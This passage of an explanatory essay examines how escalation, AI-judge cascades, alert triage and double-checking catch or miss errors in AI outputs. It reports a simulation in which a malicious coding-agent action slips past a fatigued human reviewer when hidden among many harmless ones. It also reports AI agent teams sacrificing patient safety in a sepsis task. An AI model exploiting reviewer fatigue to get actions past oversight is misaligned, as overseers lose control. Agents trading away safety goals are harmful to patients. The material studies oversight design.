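A ruling on a vague policy also needs to reach the people and systems below. If the director settles one summary and nobody changes the policy, the next junior doctor will send up the same question. But passing a ruling down also spreads any mistake in it. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its systems automatically remove every new copy. In 2022 the Board considered a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank, so the system kept removing it whoever posted it. The Board asked Meta to reassess images when users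 often win appeals against their removal, and Meta has since added a way to detect sudden surges of wrongly matched content. An organisation that uses its senior reviewers' verdicts to train or test an AI system needs a similar way to find and withdraw the wrong ones.

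## Which cases reach the higher tier

A senior reviewer can correct only the errors in the cases escalated to her. If an organisation's escalation trigger selects the wrong cases, most of its errors may get through even if its senior reviewer is excellent.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and the trigger escalates 1,000, including 200 of the wrong ones. A perfect senior reviewer would correct all 200 and still leave 300 errors. Senior A, who reverses 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, would fix 120 errors and introduce 80 new ones, leaving 460. If a better trigger caught 350 of the wrong outputs in the same number of escalated cases, Senior A would leave 355 errors.

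| Trigger | Wrong outputs among the 1,000 | Errors left by a perfect senior | Errors left by Senior A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 450 | 565 |
| Weak trigger | 200 | 300 | 460 |
| Better trigger | 350 | 150 | 355 |

Under the weak trigger, replacing Senior A with a perfect reviewer would remove 160 more errors. Keeping Senior A and improving the trigger would remove 105 more, and better triggers are easier to find than perfect reviewers. Cases that nobody escalates can also far outnumber escalated ones. In Norway, for example, consensus meetings had not discussed four-fifths of the interval cancers.

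### Passing up what you can't solve

Economists have a standard explanation of why organisations pass hard cases up. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, knowledge takes effort to acquire and experts have limited time. Most workers therefore learn to solve common problems and ask for help with the rest, while a few experts learn to solve the rare ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014) that this frees experts from routine work, so more people can draw on their knowledge.

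Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, give a simple version with two tiers. Problems range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and every level is equally likely. A worker with knowledge *x* solves the problems up to difficulty *x* and takes the remaining share, 1−*x*, to an expert who can solve anything. Each question takes the expert *t* times as long as a worker spends on one problem. The firm pays each person *w* + ½*kx*², where *w* is the price of their time and *k* sets the price of their knowledge. An expert, whose *x* is 1, earns *w* + ½*k*.

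Teaching the worker slightly more raises the wage at a rate of *kx* and saves expert time worth (*w* + ½*k*)*t*. The firm does best where the two are equal:

*x* = (*w* + ½*k*)*t*/*k*

If *w* is 0.25, *k* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.5, the worker should learn the easiest 41% of problems and pass the other 59% to the expert. If each question takes half as much of the expert's time, the worker should learn the easiest 20%. Firms therefore have a reason to hire less knowledgeable people for the first tier when questions take less of the expert's time.

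The model shows how a hierarchy can save money, but it can't be used to test whether senior people judge better, because it assumes that they do. It also assumes that workers know when they can't solve a problem and ask about it, so they never hand in a wrong answer they believe is right.

Workers sometimes make mistakes with confidence. A junior doctor who doesn't know that some melanomas are pink won't ask anyone about a pink one. AI models also make confident mistakes. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers and state its confidence, then compared its choices with people's. Its stated confidence would have distinguished a choice that matched people's from one that didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities that the model assigned internally did better, at 64% on one dataset and 73% on another, but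 many mistakes still had probabilities as high as those of correct answers.

Xu and colleagues extended the model to an AI system that makes confident mistakes. Since the system can't be trusted to ask for help, the firm has workers check every output, and it hires only workers who know enough to have done the task themselves. If checking an output takes 50% of the time needed to do the task, and redoing a wrong one takes 80%, the system saves labour on tasks the workers could already do as long as fewer than 62.5% of its outputs are wrong. This high limit depends on the workers catching every mistake. Xu and colleagues still assume that people, unlike the AI system, know exactly which problems are beyond them.

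Even so, the extension is a useful warning that first-tier reviewers need to know more as the AI system takes on harder tasks, because they can't escalate an error they don't recognise.

### What each trigger misses

An organisation can escalate a case even if no reviewer has doubts about it. The reason can be a disagreement between two reviewers, the seriousness of a possible mistake, a user complaint or a random draw.

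| Trigger | Example at the clinic | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The junior doctor isn't sure about the mole | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement | Two doctors reach different conclusions | Mistakes that both make |
| High stakes | Every draft that mentions possible cancer goes up | Mistakes in cases that look routine |
| User complaint | The patient objects to her summary | Mistakes she can't see or has no reason to contest |
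| Random audit | The director reads one draft in fifty | About 98% of all mistakes |

The cases that AI judges are unsure about tend to be ones that people also find debatable. When Jung and colleagues let AI judges decline the comparisons they were unsure of, human raters agreed with one another 81.5% of the time on the declined comparisons and 90.2% of the time on the rest. A senior reviewer may have little room to improve on a first decision when well-informed people disagree about the answer.

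Disagreement can reveal a confident mistake, but only if the other reviewer doesn't make it too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this on 5,003 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. They compared Jev, a cheap AI model that picks from a fixed list of answers and gives a probability for each, with three large language models. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. A clinic that escalated only disagreements between such models would miss nearly all of those errors.

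Some of these may not be errors in the ordinary sense. Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters on most of the rating scales, so they may have shared a stricter standard rather than a blind spot. A disagreement trigger would miss these cases either way.

Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, show what happens when one of two readers is very poor, using spinal X-rays from a drug trial. Readers score damage at 24 points on the spine. Normally two people read every patient's images, and 48.9% of patients need arbitration. With an AI system as a supporting reader, a second person read the images only if the system and the first person disagreed. They disagreed for 59.8% of patients, and 39.2% needed arbitration. The final score used only the human readings.

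The researchers then replaced the AI system with one that scored at random. It disagreed with the first reader so often that the arrangement cost as much as ordinary double reading, but the final scores were still sound. In another arrangement, where the AI system's score counted towards the result, the random scores raised the average score from about 10 to 18.9.

A model that scored every spine as healthy would be a more dangerous trigger for escalation, because its scores would match those of any reader who overlooked the damage. Chen and colleagues also tested such a model, and it distorted the average much less than the random model did, largely because about four-fifths of the points were healthy. But an average over mostly healthy spines can hide a few missed cases.

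A high-stakes trigger selects cases by how much harm a mistake would do, and decisions in those cases may be wrong no more often than in others. If only 5% are wrong, Senior A will introduce more errors than they correct. Escalation can still be worthwhile if the corrected errors are more serious than the new ones, as when a reviewer orders several needless biopsies but finds one melanoma. But the clinic must first recognise that the stakes are high. A patient who came about her knee and mentioned a mole on the way out could easily be classed as routine, especially if the AI system left the mole out of the draft.

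People may also disagree about which cases are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had AI models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or installing software. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Human reviewers might differ less, but which cases moved up under a rule to escalate "anything risky" would still depend on who applied it.

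Complaints, like court appeals, draw on what the people affected know, but they mostly reveal mistakes with unwelcome results. A patient will probably object if the system wrongly refuses to renew a prescription, but is more likely to be relieved than to complain if it wrongly calls a mole harmless.

Random audits catch few errors, but they can show how many the other triggers miss. In the example with the weak trigger, 300 of the 9,000 outputs that nobody escalated are wrong, so an audit of 300 of them should find about ten errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, gives a rule for deciding when a kind of task needs no review. An organisation that can accept an error rate of *q* should see about 3/*q* audits in a row without an error before it stops reviewing. For a rate of 1%, that means 300 clean audits, which would have only about a 5% chance of happening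 if the true rate were 1%.

The rule works only if the auditor can tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Suppose Senior A audits the 300 outputs, ten of which are wrong. Senior A will catch six of the ten and wrongly object to 29 of the other 290. Senior A will therefore report an error rate of nearly 12% when the true rate is about 3%. Audits need ground truth, or at least much slower and more careful checking than ordinary review.

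Underestimating the drafter's error rate can lead reviewers to skip checks. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the instructions for 40 reviews put the drafter's error rate at 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of those reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client.

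### Cascades of AI judges

Developers often use a large language model to judge other models' outputs, because people can't read millions of them. *Trust or Escalate* arranges these judges in a hierarchy with a statistical guarantee. A cheap model judges each case first, and the case goes to a stronger, more expensive model only if the first model's confidence is too low.

Jung and colleagues estimate the judge's confidence by simulating several human raters. They show the judge a few examples of one rater's choices, ask it to compare two new answers, and record the probability it assigns to each being preferred. They repeat this with examples from other raters, usually five in all, and average the probabilities. The judge's confidence is the average for the favoured answer, which is low if the simulated raters disagree. On one set of summaries, this method reduced the typical gap between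 GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from about 20 percentage points to 4.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, usually 500 cases that people have already judged. Suppose the target is 90% agreement between the judge and people. The procedure starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on the cases above the threshold, and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. If 100 cases pass and the judge got four wrong, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, which is within the 10% allowed. If a lower threshold admits 200 cases and the judge got 16 wrong, the observed rate is 8% but the true rate could be about 11%, so the procedure stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

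The method should meet its target for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. On comparisons of chatbot answers, it met a target of 85% agreement with people in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4, the strongest judge, handled only 17.5% of the evaluations. When GPT-4 decided every case alone, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

The cascade reached the higher figure partly by judging only 63.2% of the comparisons and leaving the rest, which are probably the hardest, for somebody else to decide. The guarantee also covers only agreement with human raters, so a mistake that the cascade shares with the raters counts as a success. Nolla's target of agreement with physicians has the same problem.

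The method's guarantee depends on agreement rising with confidence, but Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that it doesn't always. They trained a small separate model to estimate confidence, using about 3,000 extra examples for each dataset, and compared it with the simulated raters. The table gives their results for one cascade of three judges with a target of 85% agreement.

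| Dataset | Trials that met the target, simulated raters | Trials that met the target, trained estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 73.6% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 46.9% | 51.6% |

The trained estimate helped on every dataset, but on HH-RLHF a guarantee meant to hold 90% of the time still failed about half the time. An organisation that uses a cascade should therefore test it on its own new cases rather than rely on the proof.

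Confidence becomes less informative when a judge has many answers to choose from, because it has to divide its probability among all of them. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a stricter confidence threshold went with lower agreement with people, which should never happen. For one judge of summaries, it happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five candidates and 34% with 20. Their solution is to have the judge first make a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then choose from the shortlist only if it is confident. If each step is reliable 95% of the time, the final choice should agree with people about 90% of the time. With shortlists, stricter thresholds went with lower agreement in 8% of comparisons or fewer.

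A reliable threshold can't make the next judge more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch built cascades that started with Jev or a similar model, Decider, and passed uncertain cases to a large language model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, which no real user could do, the cascades beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive language models did no better as the higher tier. They mostly repeated the first judge's errors, and on six of the nine sets of cases the most accurate single judge was already a version of Decider.

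These cascades saved a lot of money because the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the cheap models, and that is a good reason to use one. But anyone who builds tiers from AI models to reduce errors should first check whether the higher tier gets right what the lower tier gets wrong. The higher tier's price and general ability don't show this.

### When the queue is full

Even a good trigger fails if nobody has time to review the cases it escalates. Companies' security teams have long had this problem. Their software raises an alert for anything suspicious, and analysts have to decide which alerts matter. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false alarms. If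 the alerts they skipped were as likely to be real as the others, the average team left about 500 real ones unexamined every day. Vectra sells products meant to solve this problem, so its figures may overstate it.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) explains why false alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million events are attacks, and a detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. It will flag 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, so only about one alert in a hundred will be real. Analysts sensibly learn to ignore the kinds of alert that usually have an innocent explanation. In effect, they add their own untested escalation trigger, and an attack that looks like one of those harmless events will get past it.

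Average workloads also understate the problem. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that sudden surges do more harm than the usual volume of alerts. If a senior team can review 1,000 cases a day and normally receives 900, a single day with 3,000 cases leaves a backlog of 2,000. The team can clear only 100 of these a day on top of its normal work, so it needs 20 days to catch up. At first, each new case waits about two days. That delay may not matter for a skin mole, but an attacker can do a lot in that time.

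The retailer Target's security software raised alerts during a major data breach in 2013. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for AI agents that sort alerts, cites the breach as an example of how a real warning can get lost among false ones. It also describes an existing system, AACT, that learns from analysts' past decisions to close harmless alerts automatically and escalate critical ones. Such systems can shorten the queue considerably while missing few attacks. But they may also learn to close the kinds of alerts that analysts wrongly dismissed in the past, so that analysts no longer see them.

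AI can also overload reviewers by producing more work for them to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By the end, AI had a part in about 90% of the changes. The number of proposed changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

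The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical human reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had time for a fixed number of careful reviews and approved the rest without careful review, though some of those changes may have needed no comment.

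The company did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, and fixes after release stayed level. The automated reviews may have made up for the lost human reviews, or the human reviews may never have caught much. But both measures are coarse, since developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem.

### How much to escalate

If reviewers get worse as their workload grows, escalating more cases could let more errors through. In Turan's model of this, a guard gives each of the 125 coding-agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person catches every dangerous action until they have done a certain number of reviews. Their chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 25 reviews, it reaches 20% after 65.

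| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed with full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that escalates too little approves dangerous actions itself, while one that escalates too much tires the reviewer, who then approves them. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that escalated 26% of routine actions kept the reviewer fresh until there were about 100 harmless ones.

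As the paper acknowledges, these results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, not from a study of human reviewers. If the modeled reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be safest. The percentages are also a poor guide for other work, because Turan's labels put about two-thirds of the actions in the dangerous categories. Security analysts report that their decisions get worse under a steady stream of false alarms, so some decline is plausible, but its size and shape will depend on the people and the task.

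Another reason to limit escalation, besides fatigue, is that Senior A sometimes blocks sound actions, which Turan's reviewer never does. Even when fresh, Senior A does more harm than good if fewer than about 14% of the cases are wrong. An organisation that can rank its outputs from most to least suspicious should therefore stop sending them to Senior A once the error rate in the next batch falls below that level, even if Senior A has time to spare. The average error rate for all escalated cases can hide this drop. Under the better trigger, 35% of the 1,000 cases are wrong overall, but if only 10 of the 200 least suspicious are, Senior A will fix six of those and break 19 sound ones. Careful audits of the cases just above and below the cut-off would show whether to move it.

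## Effort and responsibility when someone else will check

Adding a tier of reviewers can change how carefully the people below it work. Suppose a checker working alone catches 80% of the errors in a batch of AI-drafted summaries, so 20% get through. If a second checker is just as good and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. But if each catches only 60% because they rely on the other, 16% get through, which is only slightly better than one careful checker working alone. If each caught less than about 55%, the two together would miss more errors than that one checker.

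The opposite can also happen, because people dislike being overruled and may take more care when they know a senior colleague will look.

### Fear of reversal and hope of rescue

Shavell modelled the disciplining effect of appeals in 2006, separately from his argument that appeals correct errors. In his model, the judge knows the right answer but prefers a different one. Suppose the correct award is $100,000, the judge wants to award $150,000, and an appeal would cost each side $10,000. The losing side would appeal any award above $110,000, so the judge awards $110,000. The possibility of an appeal has lowered the award by $40,000 without the appeal court hearing the case. Random audits could also restrain the judge, but some audits would have to be carried out.

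The threat of appeal works less well if only one side can appeal. Social Security claimants can appeal a refusal, but nobody appeals an award that is too generous, so the threat restrains only refusals. Judges who can't predict how an appeal would end will also aim for the decision they expect from the higher court on average, which may be wrong for the case in front of them.

Shavell's judge is wilful rather than careless. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, consider a judge who can avoid mistakes by working harder. Let *m* be how much an uncorrected mistake bothers the judge, *z* how much a reversal does, and *c* the chance that the appeal court corrects a mistake. Without appeals, each mistake costs the judge *m*. With appeals, it costs

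(1−*c*)*m* + *cz*

This is more than *m* only if *z* is greater than *m*. If *c* is 60% and *m* is 10, a judge who rates a reversal at 15 now loses 13 from each mistake and has more reason to be careful. A judge who rates a reversal at 4 loses only 6.4 and has less. So appeals make judges work harder if they care mainly about their reputation, and less hard if they care mainly about the right result. (The full model also includes the effect of court errors on crime, which makes the overall result harder to predict.)

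Senior review can still reduce errors even if the first tier puts in less effort. Senior A can cut a first tier's error rate from 20% to 16%. If the first tier relaxes, the final error rate will still be below the original 20% as long as the first tier is wrong less than about a third of the time.

Feess and Sarel (2015), in *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, compare appeals to a phone's autocorrect. You might type a lunch order less carefully if the phone fixes most mistakes, but more carefully if every correction makes a noise your boss can hear. They add that a judge's effort can make the appeal more accurate. If it improves the appeal court's accuracy at least as much as the judge's own, every judge in their model works harder, whatever they care about. This is more likely where appeal courts rely on the facts gathered at trial than where they hear the whole case again. Their draft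 includes a plan for a laboratory test but no results.

This suggests a trade-off for the clinic. A medical director who starts again from the recording of the visit can catch mistakes in the junior doctor's notes, but the junior doctor may then write the notes less carefully.

Fear of reversal can also bias decisions. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) models a trial judge who favours neither party, but one party can mount a strong appeal more cheaply. If the judge minds reversals more than she values a correct result, she leans towards the stronger party in close cases, because a mistake against the weaker one is less likely to come to light. In one of Hübert's numerical examples, she must be about 56% sure that the weaker party is right before ruling for them. If she values a correct result more than she minds reversals, she leans towards the weaker party instead.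 She also works less hard, because she counts on the loser to expose her mistakes.

People who review prescription renewals may face a similar pressure. Patients mostly complain about refusals, so a reviewer who hates being overruled has a reason to approve doubtful requests.

### Two people watching one machine

These models can't show how much people actually reduce their effort. Psychologists have measured this in experiments on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard on a shared task than on the same task alone.

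In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to monitor an automated system, whose 144 conclusions they could check against the raw data. Some did this alone, while others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

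People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 conclusions on average, and people with a partner checked 85. These rates, 78% and 59%, are close to the 80% and 60% in the invented example. Between them, the two members of a pair checked 125 conclusions on average, which was not reliably more than one person working alone. If both had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen their cases independently, they would have covered about 137. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less, so the gap between them widened.

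That experiment measured effort rather than missed errors, because the automated system never failed. Domeinski and colleagues had already found in 2007 that people check less when they have a partner, according to Cymek and colleagues. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, tested 46 people and found that those with partners were also more likely to miss unexpected failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people with partners found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's.

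The second checker can also make less effort if the first seems reliable. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. For one group, a robot arm supposedly inspected the boards first and marked the defects it found. It marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five. The students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

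Both groups examined nearly the whole surface of the boards, so tracking where people looked would not have revealed a problem. The researchers think the students who followed the robot paid less attention to what they saw. The robot's marks may also have drawn their eyes away from the unmarked defects. Either way, the second tier may find it harder to notice the first tier's remaining mistakes as the first tier improves.

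### Double-checking medicines

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, whereas a nurse who gives a child the wrong dose could do serious harm. Many hospitals therefore require two nurses to check certain medicines.

Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing how the nurses had checked it. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 doses, but nurses checked only 36 of these (1%) independently. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by announcing the dose she had calculated.

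Where the rules required a double-check, doing one made no detectable difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Too few checks were independent for the study to show whether independent checks work.

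Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 doses that didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have asked for. But more careful nurses may also ask for more checks, so this doesn't prove that the second look prevented errors.

An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If each check took as long as it did in the children's hospital, preventing one error would take about 125 hours of checking. That may be worthwhile for chemotherapy but probably isn't for a mild painkiller.

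Some nurses seem to regard the second check as a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called primed checking "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on her last three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found practical reasons for skipping checks, such as interruptions, heavy workloads and no second nurse nearby. They also cite earlier research suggesting that two checkers may each leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior nurse has prepared. Differences in rank can therefore weaken a check even when the senior nurse prepares the dose and the junior nurse checks it.

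### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents can also leave problems for someone else to deal with, even though the agents have no careers to protect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks, using five of Anthropic's models. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder.

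In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients in 100. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each discharged, that would cost about $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

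Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

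Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. The table shows how many percentage points some of these added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the five models. The score was the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and, in the other, the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
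| Single agent, for comparison | +24 | +12 |
| Team with a group chat | +13 | +4 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 | +2 |
| Team with a written safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | +32 | +9 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It had to make sure the finished program was safe, and it could change any file, whoever had written it. The document set out the safety requirements, and the manager wrote it before dividing up the work. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. The lead's small gain on the news task could be due to chance.

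Escalation didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. In that arrangement, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. Making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program didn't close the gap either, nor did having the manager or other agents review each part. This is probably because an agent that never runs the whole program may have no concern to report.

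The transcripts support this explanation. An AI model read them and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which could be chance. The researchers call the pattern diffusion of responsibility, a term psychologists use for bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others. They add that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can cause other problems.

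A higher safety score doesn't mean better judgment here, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, at four times the target cost. The experiment shows which goal the teams favoured, judged against what the same model did alone. But the safety lead ran on the same model as the other coders, so its success on the sepsis task can't have come from greater ability. It had a clear duty to look for problems and the authority to fix them.

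### Keeping both tiers careful

Individual feedback has the most direct support as a remedy. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who worked in pairs but expected feedback afterwards on their own performance monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did. Manzey and colleagues also found less loafing when people expected such feedback. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997), an experiment on routine error-checking, found that accountability could improve accuracy and make people spend longer on the task, but that a backup check could either strengthen or obscure accountability.

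The clinic could therefore record the junior doctor's conclusion before anyone else sees the case, and later show her how often she was right rather than how often the senior physician agreed with her.

Keeping the two judgments separate also helps. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, paired up 198 people to look for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

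Another option is to give the checkers separate duties, so that one looks for errors about medicines and the other for errors about symptoms. This makes it clear who missed an error. If each catches 80% of the errors in their own half, 20% get through, slightly more than the 16% that get past two relaxed checkers who both read everything. But each has half as much to look for, and if that raises their catch rate above 84%, dividing the work lets fewer errors through.

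Where real errors are rare, planted ones can give checkers feedback. *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted errors and hazards, found that staff typically spotted or avoided six of eight. Only 55% noticed a documented allergy. Staff typically completed just one of the seven steps in the double-check, and doctors did no better than nurses. The exercise shows that planted errors can reveal weak checking, but it doesn't show that they make people more careful afterwards. They probably would if each person learned their own result, because that kind of feedback reduced loafing in the laboratory.

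Senior reviewers should get planted errors too, especially if the first tier is good, because they will otherwise see so few errors that they may stop expecting any. Someone also has to track the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers miss before the errors reach a patient's record.

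## How reviewers of different expertise check AI outputs

Planting errors in AI outputs would also be a good way to test whether senior reviewers catch more mistakes than junior ones. But nobody seems to have published a study that randomly assigns outputs with known errors to junior and senior reviewers. Researchers have measured how well particular groups check AI outputs, and how much AI help changes the work of junior and senior people, but neither kind of study directly tests whether escalation finds more errors.

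### Planted errors and the people who missed them

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people checking an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve raters from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the system's score and reasoning for each quality, said how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had secretly moved some of the system's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and 26 of these planted errors passed their later checks.

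The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores and 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 55% of four-point errors and 29% of two-point errors. They knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

By the net-gain condition, reviewers who catch 44% of errors and object to sound scores as often as these raters did reduce errors only if more than about 19% of the scores are wrong. Among the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, six (7%) were more than a point off. In 100 scores like those, the raters would catch about three of the seven errors and object to about nine sound scores. This estimate is rough because people may be better or worse at catching natural errors than planted ones.

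The raters rarely changed their own scores, even when they saw that the system was wrong. They revised 21% of their scores where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the system was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But the raters had scored each video before seeing the system's answer, so those who were already right had no reason to change. Failing to act on a doubt would be a serious fault in a reviewer who has to approve or correct an AI draft, because any error would stay in the draft.

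One researcher set the answer key after seeing both the raters' scores and the system's comments, which could have biased the key towards the system. When the researchers used the raters' own original scores as the key instead, the raters were about as good at telling planted errors from sound scores.

These raters were experts in teaching but not in every subject the videos covered. In one biology video, the narrator said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, but they copy it before meiosis begins. All 12 raters accepted the claim, including one who commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system caught the mistake, and a new biology teacher might have caught it too.

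*DeepFact* (2026) tested people whose expertise was closer to the material. PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports, including hidden test claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false. The researchers made the false ones by altering genuine sentences, for example by attributing a finding to the wrong source or stretching it to cover another field. When later shown which claims had been planted, the specialists confirmed that they were fair tests. The paper presents the results under the heading "The Unreliability of Expert Verification".

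### When AI help closes the gap

In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), two junior, two mid-level and two senior radiologists each read 500 mammograms, once with an AI system and once without, at least a month apart. They graded each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The AI system showed them its grade, its confidence and the areas it marked as suspicious.

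The table gives their macro-F1 scores. For each grade, this measure combines the share of true cases that a reader found with the share of the reader's calls that were right. It then averages the results across grades, so a reader can't score well by getting only the common grades right.

| Reader | Score alone | Score with AI | Reading time alone | Reading time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (1–5 years) | 36.5 | 52.5 | 61 seconds | 33 seconds |
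| Mid-level (6–10 years) | 46.1 | 56.4 | 38 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Senior (more than 10 years) | 51.1 | 55.0 | 52 seconds | 24 seconds |
| AI system alone | 52.9 | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Without AI help, the senior radiologists scored 14.6 points higher than the junior ones. With AI help, the gap was 2.5 points, and the mid-level radiologists scored highest.

The junior radiologists may have mostly copied the AI system rather than become better judges, though. With its help, they scored almost exactly what it scored alone, and they agreed with each other much more than before. The mid-level and senior radiologists scored two to four points above the system when they used it, so they seem to have added some judgment of their own.

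If junior reviewers copy the AI system's opinion into their reports, those reports will look like separate human judgments that support the system, and a senior colleague who reads them might trust them too much.

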